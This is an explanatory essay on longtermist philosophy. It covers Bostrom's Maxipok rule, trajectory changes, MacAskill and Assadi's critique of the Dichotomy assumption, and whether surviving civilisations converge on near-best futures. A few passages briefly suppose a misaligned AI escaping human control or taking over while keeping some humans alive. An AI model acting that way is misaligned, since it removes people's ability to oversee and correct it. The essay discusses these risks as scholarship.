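# From survival to flourishing: how longtermist work on the quality of the future grew, 2023 to 2026

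## Longtermism and its focus on survival before 2023

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. It developed among academic philosophers, many of them at Oxford, and within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. For about two decades, most longtermists concentrated on keeping humanity from destroying itself. Between 2023 and 2026, some of them also turned to the question of how good the future will be if humanity survives.

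In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a stronger version of longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in the most important decisions people make today. Arguments for it usually rely on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By this measure, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth ten lives, so it is better than saving five for certain.

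Longtermists also don't consider a harm less bad merely because it happens later. Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. A discount rate of 5% a year makes the earlier injury more than a hundred times as bad as the later one, which Beckstead finds very implausible.

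An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys nearly all of the future's potential value. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026) adds the case of an AI that takes over and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, as people conserve giant pandas. Humans can therefore still exist after an existential catastrophe. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord (2023) suggests that a future can keep at most about a tenth of its potential value and still count as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a future that keeps a third of its potential value has "survived", even though it has lost the rest.

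### Why survival came first

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1% might also prevent nearly all of civilised history. He expected classical utilitarians to agree because of the lost happiness. He also expected agreement from people who care little about total happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, because the highest achievements in these areas would presumably lie ahead.

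In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people. On these assumptions, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom argued that whether settlement happens at all still matters far more than when, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could bring settlement forward by years or decades at most. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million. He concluded that for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He later turned this into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which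 is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

Bostrom did not claim that every moral view leads to this conclusion. If we have duties only to people who exist now or will exist in any case, and none of them will live to see the stars settled, extinction would be a very large disaster, comparable to world poverty or disease. Reducing the risk would then be one important cause among several.

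Beckstead reached a similar result from smaller numbers. He gave humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it got that far, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. That makes an expected future of at least 10 billion years. Reducing existential risk by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years of civilisation. He valued this at 100 or more times the gain from making the present century go twice as well. He set aside the indirect effects of a better century but admitted they might be large.

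Effective altruists often compare causes by scale (how much good solving the problem would do), neglectedness (how little effort others put in) and tractability (how much of the problem extra effort would solve). Beckstead's reasons for finding existential risk the most attractive target fit these criteria fairly well. The threats are real, and markets, governments and philanthropists have little incentive to deal with them. Efforts to reduce them can succeed even if nobody knows much about the far future. There were also precedents, since astronomers had tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth and governments had set up disease surveillance.

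By 2020 Ord was most worried about artificial intelligence. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported that he put the chance of one from AI at one in ten, with engineered pandemics a distant second. He offered these as personal estimates, accurate to within an order of magnitude. The worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the work people do, though writers differ on the threshold. Its makers might fail to give it the goals they intend, and a very capable system with the wrong goals could escape human control. Alignment is the work of giving AI the intended goals. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe.

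Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, disputes the calculations. Bostrom reasoned in a later version of his argument that if the Earth can support 10¹⁶ future lives, then cutting the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻⁸ is worth 10⁸ (100 million) lives. Thorstad accepts the multiplication but objects that humanity faces the risk again every century. The risk per century would have to fall to one or two in a million for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting the billion years in Bostrom's example. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent.

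Thorstad then reworks a published estimate of what it costs to save a year of life through biosecurity. Under one of the estimate's three sets of assumptions, the cost ranges from $31 to $1,600. When he adds a 20% risk of catastrophe from all causes in every century, the range rises to $12,500 to $625,000. The benchmark for good global health charities is about $100. With a background risk of 1%, the original figures barely change. The case for preventing extinction therefore depends heavily on whether risk, which may be high now, will soon drop and stay low. Ord thinks it can. If he is wrong, that case becomes weaker by orders of magnitude. The case for improving the quality of the far future also weakens, since a civilisation that will probably not last has less future to improve.

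### Trajectory changes

Longtermists had an alternative to focusing on survival from early on. Beckstead quoted Bostrom's rule and replied that it does not follow from the size of the future. He argued that an existential risk of x% matters so much because it reduces the future's expected value by x%, so anything else that made the whole future better or worse by a comparable fraction would matter in the same way. For example, a persistent shift in values or social norms might make the future a hundredth or a millionth better without any catastrophe being involved. He granted that preventing a catastrophe would be the bigger success, but said a small lasting improvement might be significantly easier to achieve.

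Beckstead called such shifts trajectory changes. He described the world's trajectory as something like a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. Some good deeds only move the world along those lines faster. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later. The framing of the US Constitution is different because other framers could easily have written another document, and the one adopted has been hard to change since. Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change. Later writers narrowed the term, and *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, limits it to improvements that don't come from preventing existential catastrophe. In this narrower sense, now the common one, a trajectory change is a lasting change in how valuable the future is, given that no existential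 catastrophe occurs.

Although this option was visible in 2013, it was neglected over the next decade, and Beckstead's text explains much of the reason. He did not think it would be effective to guess at specific trajectory changes, because there were so many possibilities and so few had foreseeable effects. He instead suggested improving education, science and politics, and spreading humanitarian values. These broad measures gave researchers and donors very little to start on compared with asteroid tracking or AI alignment.

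William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gave the idea a much larger audience. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, based about half of his case on survival and half on values. His main historical example was the abolition of slavery, which he argued was not inevitable and owed much to particular campaigners. He also warned of value lock-in, in which the values that prevail at some moment become effectively permanent, and saw AGI as one possible cause.

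Ord's 2023 essay compares the two options on one scale. He draws a curve for the value of humanity at each moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, which equals the average height (v̄) times the duration (τ). The value now is v₀ and the value at the end is v_τ. He then works out how much value each of four idealised changes would add, and compares them with existential risk reduction.

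| Change | What it does | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Progress arrives δt years sooner | (v_τ − v₀) δt |
| Speed-up | Progress runs faster throughout, by a factor γ | (v_τ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ) τ |
| Gain | Value rises by a fixed amount δv at every moment | δv τ |
| Enhancement | Value rises at every moment by a factor γ | (γ − 1) v̄ τ |
| Existential risk reduction | The chance of survival rises by a factor γ | (γ − 1) v̄ τ |

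The formulas for advancements and speed-ups assume that humanity's end date is fixed. If faster progress also brings the end closer, both make an otherwise good future worse, because people pass through the same history in less time. Even with a fixed end date, advancements compare poorly with improving the odds of survival. If humanity could last a million years, reaching everything a year sooner is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in those odds, and Ord thinks the improvement in odds is much easier to achieve.

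The last two rows are the ones that matter for the later debate, because both describe changes that multiply the expected value of the future. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies it by 81/80, or 1.0125, and so does making every moment of the future 1.25% better.

For Ord, the remaining difference between preventing existential catastrophes and enhancing the future is whether the improvement would have come about anyway. Even a very good reform counts as a temporary benefit if later generations would have made it themselves. Preventing an existential catastrophe passes this test almost by definition, since nobody could undo the catastrophe later. Most proposed enhancements do not pass it easily. Ord thinks the most likely exceptions are changes made just before some kind of lock-in, such as improvements to the values that will guide humanity from then on. The formulas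 do not settle which kind of work is better. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney consider whether the case for longtermism rests on a small set of risks or extends to many ways of improving the far future, but reach no firm conclusion.

### People and money around 2022 and 2023

Data for this period are patchy. In *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Todd (2021) gave estimates for 2019 that he called extremely rough: about 44% of effective altruist funding went to global health, 13% to farm animal welfare, and 10% each to biosecurity and risks from AI. AI was more prominent in the allocation of people than of money. Todd thought the most pressing gap was in "broad longtermism", meaning work for the long-term future that does not target one particular risk. Longtermists lost one of their largest funders when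 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. There is little data for 2023, but a commenter on the forum copy of Todd's article took an updated funding spreadsheet to show that most of the money still went to global health and development. Survival dominated longtermist thinking, but most of the wider movement's money seems to have helped people already alive.

### The position by 2026

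By January 2026 the case for trajectory changes had become more specific. In an article for the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi argued that within the coming century AGI could lock in arrangements for world government, the legal rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. Where Beckstead had suggested education and better values, they proposed reauthorisation clauses in major treaties, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and steps to keep any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI.

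## Maxipok and the assumption that futures are near-worthless or near-best

Someone who follows Maxipok would support measures like these only if they made an existential catastrophe less likely. A temporary ban on claiming resources in space might lead to a fairer civilisation for millions of years, but a fair civilisation and an unfair one both count as "OK" if they avoid catastrophe. Whether treating them alike is a mistake depends on how much futures without an existential catastrophe differ in value, and on whether anyone alive today can affect which one comes about.

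### Bostrom's rule of thumb

Maxipok is slightly older than *Astronomical Waste*, the 2003 paper whose reasoning people often use to defend it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) suggested that people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole should "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning "any outcome that avoids existential disaster". He called this "a rule of thumb, a prima facie suggestion", because people have other moral aims too. He wanted it to help them set priorities, because moral effort easily drifts towards projects that feel good. Reducing existential risk gives people little of that feeling, since the risks do not yet make any living creature suffer.

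Bostrom also described Maxipok as a kind of satisficing rule, meaning a rule for seeking a good enough outcome instead of the best one. The later dispute arose because Maxipok sorts outcomes only into okay and not okay, which puts a mediocre civilisation in the same class as a superb one.

Bostrom put it more bluntly in *Astronomical Waste*, writing that for standard utilitarians, the instruction to maximise expected utility simplifies to minimising existential risk. But the paper compares reducing that risk only with settling space sooner, and does not consider improving what a surviving civilisation does with its resources. Bostrom restated Maxipok in a 2013 paper in almost the same words, still as a rule of thumb that "may be useful".

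Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, set out Bostrom's reasoning as a series of premises. The first premises lead from the enormous expected size of humanity's future to the claim that humanity's long-term potential matters most. The next is that if some actions noticeably reduce existential risk, then what it is best to do depends mainly on their effect on that risk. Beckstead saw no good argument for this premise, since other trajectory changes might improve the future more effectively. He proposed replacing "reduce existential risk" with "change our development trajectory", a phrase he used broadly to include preventing catastrophes. This change makes the argument more plausible but gives people less guidance.

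Bostrom accepted in 2013 that the usefulness of his rule depends on how possible futures are distributed in value. He made the point in an e-mail about a draft of Beckstead's post, which Beckstead printed under the published version. Bostrom warned that a philosopher can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until all that remains is something like "do what is best". He thought the concept of existential risk was more useful the more likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If plausible futures vary continuously in value, he wrote, people need "a more complicated calculation". He called extinction quite dichotomous and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. But he allowed that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously,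 and that the long-term outcome might vary with them.

Beckstead replied that people would need high confidence in this convergence before Bostrom's argument alone could put existential risk first.

### Splitting an action's impact in two

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives the disagreement a mathematical form. MacAskill and Assadi compare any action x with a baseline action b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money they control. They use four quantities:

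- P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action x.
- P_b is the same probability under the baseline.
- K_x is the expected value of the future if someone takes action x and no existential catastrophe happens.
- K_b is the same expected value under the baseline.

The scale sets the value of an existential catastrophe at zero. The expected value of action x is then P_x K_x, and that of the baseline is P_b K_b. The difference between them is the action's overall impact, which splits into two parts:

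Overall impact = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The first part, (P_x − P_b)K_b, is the existential impact, which is the change in the chance of survival multiplied by the value survival would have had without the action. The second part, P_x(K_x − K_b), is the trajectory impact, which is the change in the value of a surviving future multiplied by the chance of survival with the action. The two parts add up to P_x K_x − P_b K_b because the P_x K_b terms cancel. Because the formula gives every catastrophe a value of zero, it leaves out actions that make a catastrophe less terrible without preventing it, such as sparing its survivors some suffering.

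MacAskill and Assadi then describe a case they call Strong World Government, in which advanced bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If survival without the world government has a value of 1, and there are no other risks, the numbers are as follows.

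| | No world government | World government |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of survival | 0.99 | 1 |
| Value if humanity survives | 1 | 0.95 |
| Expected value | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The existential impact of forming the government is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The overall impact is −0.04, so the government makes the future worse in expectation, yet anyone who follows Maxipok must support it. Other existential risks that the government does not affect would not change the ranking, since they would reduce both expected values by the same proportion. A defender of Maxipok also cannot easily count the 5% loss as an existential catastrophe, because an existential catastrophe means losing nearly all of the future's value.

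The result depends on the loss being permanent. Suppose the government has a probability p of lasting, and does no long-term damage if it falls. The expected loss is then 0.05p, which exceeds the gain of 0.01 only if p is above 20%. Someone who thinks authoritarian governments nearly always collapse eventually should therefore follow Maxipok here. The example shows that Maxipok can give the wrong answer, but how often it does in practice depends on how long the effects of political and moral changes last.

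### What Maxipok needs

A rule of thumb is hard to prove or disprove, so *Beyond Existential Risk* replaces it with a more precise claim. The claim is that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is also close to near-best on existential impact. As example thresholds, MacAskill and Assadi suggest 90% of the maximum for "near-best" and 88% for "close to near-best".

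Suppose the best available action scores 100 on each measure. Under the precise version of Maxipok, any action that scores 90 or more overall must then score at least 88 on existential impact. A constitutional reform with an existential impact of 40 and a trajectory impact of 55 would break this rule, because it would score 95 overall but only 40 on existential impact. The rule therefore leaves almost no room for an excellent action whose benefits come mainly from making a surviving future better.

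MacAskill and Assadi think the main support for Maxipok is Dichotomy, the assumption that possible futures cluster at near-zero value and at some very high value, with little between. They define a future's value as the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe, so anything good or bad that aliens do independently does not count. If Dichotomy holds, a graph of how likely each possible value is has two tall peaks with almost nothing between them, and it keeps this shape "no matter what actions we take". People can shift probability from the lower peak to the upper one, but no reform can make a future halfway between them likely.

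Dichotomy does not imply Maxipok by itself. MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions, which they consider fairly innocuous:

- People can meaningfully change the total probability of catastrophe. If they could not, no action would have much existential impact, and small differences among surviving futures might be all that anyone could affect.
- Differences in value within each cluster are very small compared with the difference between the clusters.

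The second assumption has to be stronger than it sounds. Suppose all surviving futures have values between 0.98 and 1. The gap between the clusters is then about fifty times as wide as the upper cluster. But improving a surviving future from 0.98 to 1 adds 0.02, twice as much as reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Maxipok follows only if the improvements people can make within a cluster are small compared with the changes they can make to the probability of catastrophe. If a group can reduce existential risk by at most one in a million, even tiny differences among surviving futures could matter to its choices.

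Dichotomy also looks doubtful at first sight. If one person became dictator of a permanently stable world, the future could presumably be anything from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. A defender could still argue that surviving civilisations converge on a near-best form, that value has a low ceiling, or that the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all others. One could also defend Maxipok without Dichotomy by claiming that the effects of everything except catastrophes eventually fade.

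A commenter on Beckstead's 2013 post gave a more practical reason to expect only two kinds of outcome. On this view, people either build a stable, self-improving AI with good goals or lose the chance forever. This is most plausible if a single AI system ends up in control of everything, and less plausible if power remains spread among many people, companies, states and AI systems, since some of them might use it well and others badly.

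### Dividing the future's resources

*Beyond Existential Risk* bases one of its two general objections to Dichotomy on that possibility. Groups with different values might divide the resources of space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. Some might use their share in the best possible way, while others might produce much less value. The value of the future as a whole could then fall anywhere between almost nothing and the best possible.

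This holds even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than any other, an assumption that would otherwise favour Dichotomy. Suppose a group that makes the best use controls 30% of all resources, and everyone else gets a thousandth as much value from each unit. The future then has about 30% of its maximum value. If the group's share rises to 31%, the future's value rises to about 31% of the maximum. The objection also applies if most societies converge on something near-best, as long as a few powerful ones do not. Individuals may also divide their resources, spending some on themselves, some on what is truly good and some on mistaken moral causes.

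People today could in principle affect these shares. If better moral views had slightly more influence when settlement began, the expected value of the far future would rise slightly. This would be a trajectory impact, because the gain would not come from preventing an existential catastrophe. In the example above, one more percentage point of resources for the first group adds about 0.01 to expected value if survival is nearly certain. One more percentage point of survival probability adds about 0.003, because survival is worth only 0.3. This comparison does not account for whether moving resources is as easy as reducing risk. People would also have to know which moral views are better, and that is much harder to agree on than whether extinction would be bad.

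MacAskill and Assadi admit that the argument is less clear if value has a low ceiling. A modest share of resources might then be enough to bring the future close to that ceiling, whatever other groups did with the rest. They reply that those groups might produce suffering or other bad things. If there is no matching limit on how bad things can get, the future as a whole could be anywhere from somewhat good to almost as bad as possible, depending on how much of the universe those groups control.

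A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought dividing resources could support Dichotomy instead. If there were only two or three groups, a change in their shares would make a large difference. But with a vast number of groups, the good and bad ones might average out, and nearly all surviving futures would have about the same total value. That value would be hard to influence, so the most important task would be to avoid extinction before the division.

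This is a good objection, because Dichotomy requires surviving futures to be similar in value, not necessarily near the maximum. But averaging only works this way if the groups' values vary independently. Groups descended from one civilisation might share its faults, and if they all relied on a few AI systems, they might also share those systems' goals. A change made before the groups separated could then affect the average across all of them. MacAskill and Assadi's argument is strongest if a few groups hold most of the power, or if many groups inherit their values from a common source.

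### Uncertainty about Dichotomy

Nobody knows whether surviving civilisations will converge, whether value has a ceiling, or how much better the best use of resources is than a typical one. Someone might give equal credence to a theory that futures cluster near worthless and near best, and a theory that surviving futures spread evenly across the scale. Averaging the two leaves substantial probability in the middle, so the combined distribution does not satisfy Dichotomy.

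*Beyond Existential Risk* presents this argument but calls it too quick, because the theories may differ in how much they imply is at stake. Suppose survival is worth 1 on the two-humped theory and 0.5 on average on the other theory. A political reform does nothing on the first theory but raises the value of survival by 0.1 on the second. With equal credence in each, and survival nearly certain, the reform is worth 0.05, while reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth only 0.0075. Now suppose survival is worth 1,000 on the two-humped theory. The reform is still worth 0.05, but the reduction in risk is worth about 5, a hundred times as much. A person only half convinced of Dichotomy should then act almost as if it were certainly true.

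MacAskill and Assadi therefore ask whether the best futures would be much better if Dichotomy held. They consider this separately for each possible defence of it.

Someone who makes the defence from convergence might argue that more is at stake if civilisations do converge on the good. If they do not converge, the argument goes, then moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, is probably false, and less is at stake in how people use the universe. MacAskill and Assadi reject the step from non-convergence to the falsity of moral realism, because people could discover moral truths and not care about them, or could arrange never to hear the arguments that would change their minds. They find the step from there to lower stakes hard to assess.

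To assess the idea that value has a ceiling, MacAskill and Assadi need to compare amounts of value across moral theories. They try five methods because philosophers have no agreed way to do this. One method assumes that all theories agree on the size of the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. Another assumes that they agree on the size of a smaller gap, such as the one between the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe. None of the five methods makes the best outcomes better if value has a low ceiling, and some make them worse.

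The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all others. Here two of the five methods do favour Dichotomy: the stubbed-toe method and one that assumes value varies equally widely across outcomes on every theory.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that these methods lead to absurd results. Suppose one view holds that the best use of resources is ten times better than typical uses, and a less likely view holds that it is a thousand times better. The second view may dominate because so much more is at stake. But other views hold that the best use is 100,000 times better, or ten billion times better. It seems unreasonable to consider each of these a hundred times less likely than the one before, so the more extreme view always dominates and the expected value has no limit. They compare this to the St Petersburg game, a bet that has an infinite expected payoff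 even though it usually pays very little. They conclude that the two methods probably give too much weight to views with extreme upsides.

Longtermists may find this reply uncomfortable, since the case for strong longtermism also relies on multiplying small probabilities by enormous values. Anyone who accepts that reasoning about the size of the future needs a reason to reject it here. MacAskill and Assadi have a better reply: resources might still be divided. If the best use of resources is enormously better than the rest, the share that goes to it also matters enormously, and people might be able to change that share by means other than preventing a catastrophe. Their case against Dichotomy therefore depends more on the possibility of division than on uncertainty alone.

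### Is Maxipok still a useful heuristic?

*Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's short summary of the article, discusses what longtermists should do "if Maxipok is false". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Maxipok is a heuristic, which cannot be true or false, and that people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. The commenter contrasted it with "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone trying to do the most good should adopt Maxipok as a guiding principle. They had argued against that claim before, even while roughly accepting Dichotomy, because other heuristics might work better.

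Bostrom's hedges in 2002 and 2013 support this reading, though "priority number one, two, three and four" is much closer to the strong version. The objection is also stronger against the summary than against the full article, which openly replaces Bostrom's wording with a more precise claim. The commenter accepted that, but doubted that people who used to believe in Maxipok would have endorsed the replacement. If Maxipok is only a heuristic, Strong World Government does not refute it, because any simple rule will lead to bad choices in some cases. Critics would have to identify a rule that does better overall.

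In place of Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi propose that longtermists work on "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They want longtermists to "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". Both the risk of bioterrorism and the proposed world government would qualify as grand challenges. But the 0.1% threshold only identifies important issues. To decide whether to form the government, people would still have to estimate how much it would damage the future and for how long. Maxipok doesn't require this estimate. The forum commenter complained that MacAskill and Assadi had not shown that their suggestions would do better in expectation than Maxipok.

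Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on. Another forum commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals avoid this difficulty, because rivals can delay a decision about space resources without agreeing on how to use them. Maxipok can also be hard to apply. A reader of MacAskill and Assadi's newsletter noted that people who want to reduce AI risk disagree about whether to slow development or to press on and solve alignment before less careful developers build something dangerous.

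The first forum commenter also offered a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects that lead away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible. These lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes by Ord's standard. The commenter accepted that there would be exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a good civilisation and a worthless one.

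Much of the remaining disagreement is about how common such exceptions are. If most harmful lock-ins are that severe, people who follow Maxipok already have reason to prevent them, and will make mistakes mainly in cases like Strong World Government. But if lock-ins that remove 5%, 20% or 50% of the future's value are common, people who follow Maxipok will overlook many of their best opportunities.

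## Whether a surviving civilisation would reach a near-best future

If surviving civilisations nearly always reach a near-best future, futures that lose 20% or 50% of their potential value will be rare. Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, and William MacAskill wrote two Forethought essays on whether civilisations would do so. MacAskill (2025) collected both in *Better Futures*. *No Easy Eutopia* is about how many of the futures open to humanity would be near-best, and *Convergence and Compromise* is about whether people would deliberately bring one about.

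Moorhouse and MacAskill measure each future against the best feasible one, which humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well. Extinction has a value of zero, a "mostly-great" future has at least half the value of the best feasible future, and a eutopia has at least 90%. The percentages describe gambles, so a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than the certainty of a future worth 40% of the best. A low percentage doesn't mean that people would be miserable. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse pointed out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still be far better than today's world.

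### Would civilisations converge on the best values?

Dichotomy is the assumption that futures cluster near worthless and near best. One defence of it is that any decent civilisation will keep improving until it is near-best. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, where a planet either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Likewise, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might inevitably go on to achieve 90%, while a worse one would drift towards zero. This could happen because people discover what is morally right and act on it, or because cultural evolution pushes every society into much the same form.

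MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal world dictator might ignore moral truths or avoid learning them, and that cultural evolution would have little influence on someone without rivals. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought even a dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly-great future.

For convergence to work, most people with power would have to agree about what is good, be right about it, and want to bring it about. They would also have to want whatever is best, not only what they now believe is best. Someone who helps the poor out of sympathy may keep doing so after learning that something else would do more good.

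Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the extent to which people agree today weak evidence that they would agree in the future. Health and money help with almost any aim, so people with different ultimate values can all favour them. Better technology would let people pursue their ultimate values directly. Someone who cares only about pleasure might create minds in constant bliss with hardly any desires, and someone who cares about satisfying desires would see little value in them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

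The end of slavery and the spread of democracy don't necessarily show that values improve on their own, because the people who judge these changes to be progress got their values from the same history. Much of the progress also came from groups who protested, went on strike and argued on their own behalf. Chickens cannot do this, and people could design digital minds that never complain, so similar progress may not extend to them.

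Superintelligent AI advisers could correct the factual and logical errors that cause some moral disagreement. Whether this would be enough to produce agreement depends partly on whether moral truths exist. If they do, they may be so alien that few people want to act on them. If they don't, people who begin with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same moral views. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which of a vast number of possible experiences are best.

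A commenter on a summary of MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) suggested that convergence could happen slowly, with a few people who look for moral truth gradually persuading everyone else. Moorhouse replied that this works only if better moral views are also more persuasive, and that bad ideas may spread more easily. The main question is whether being true helps an idea spread, because even a slight advantage could decide the outcome if people have enough time.

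Another argument for convergence starts from wealth. Suppose people's preferences have this form, which economists call quasilinear:

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is what a person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral goods. The function f rises more and more slowly, because a second house adds less than the first. The function g is roughly a straight line, because saving a thousand lives is about a thousand times as good as saving one.

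For example, suppose a person's utility is U = 200√x + y, where x is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and y is the number they spend on moral goods. One more dollar of personal spending adds 100/√x, which falls to 1, the same as a dollar spent on moral goods, when x reaches 10,000. A person with less than $10,000 therefore spends it all on themselves, but a person with $1 million spends 99% of it on moral goods. If people care only a tenth as much about moral goods, they spend their first $1 million on themselves, but a person with $1 billion still spends 99.9% of it on moral goods. If AI makes people millions of times richer, even those with faint moral concern could spend nearly all their resources on moral goods.

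MacAskill and Assadi accept that most resources would go to whatever people want in unlimited amounts, but those things need not be good. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as a hobby. Some selfish desires have a limit for each person but not for a group. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive can stop once they are, but if many people want this, they all have to keep competing. People might also have mistaken moral goals, such as building ever more temples to their god.

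Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider how much billionaires give. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is weak evidence against the argument from wealth, because billionaires reinvest most of their income. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that giving may be 20% to 50% of what billionaires spend, which is a large share but well below the 99% in the example.

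### Is a good future already close to the best?

Convergence would be unnecessary if near-best futures were easy to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly as good as the best, and fussy if it counts only a narrow range. More precisely, they suppose humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcomes. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures would then be very unlikely, say below 1%.

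An easygoing person might be content with a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

It is hard to imagine anything much better. MacAskill and Assadi's own common-sense intuition is that no future is good enough to justify giving up common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of it, with painless extinction otherwise. One way to explain this is that value has a ceiling:

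V(o) = f(Σ vᵢ(o))

Here vᵢ(o) is the wellbeing of person i in outcome o, and people who never exist count as zero. The function f always rises with total wellbeing but never passes a fixed limit. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is one such function, with a limit of 1. If common-sense utopia contains 2 units of wellbeing, its value is tanh(2), or about 0.96. A future with a billion times as much wellbeing would be better by less than 0.04.

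Refusing the gamble supports only a much weaker claim, that common-sense utopia is worth more than a thousandth of the better future. To count it as mostly great, people would also have to prefer it to a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Many might, but refusing the first gamble doesn't show that they would.

A ceiling on value also helps to avoid fanaticism, the implication that a tiny chance of an enormous gain can outweigh any certain good. If value rises in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across the reachable universe, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. With a ceiling of 1, a one-in-a-billion chance of a good outcome is worth at most a billionth.

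Despite these attractions, MacAskill and Assadi don't think a ceiling supports Dichotomy. The ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it, but high enough that the present world is not already close, or there would be little to gain from a long future.

What the ceiling applies to also matters. If it applies to the whole universe, people would need to know how well ancient societies and distant aliens fared to decide what to do today, which MacAskill and Assadi find absurd. If there are many alien civilisations, humanity can also change the total only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so in practice value would rise in proportion to the resources humanity used well. With about 20 billion galaxies in reach, an ideal civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would then achieve about one 20-billionth of the best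 feasible value. A ceiling on the difference humanity makes would avoid this result, but it can favour one option even when another gives the universe a better chance of reaching any given level of value.

MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and find it fairly plausible that one ten times as large would be ten times as bad. If this holds at every size, there is no limit to how bad a future can be, and bad futures could vary enormously in value instead of clustering. Someone who accepts this but thinks value has a low upper limit might hope for extinction. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, so on this view the worst feasible future would be more than 10²² times as bad as common-sense utopia is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of it would make survival worse than extinction in expectation.

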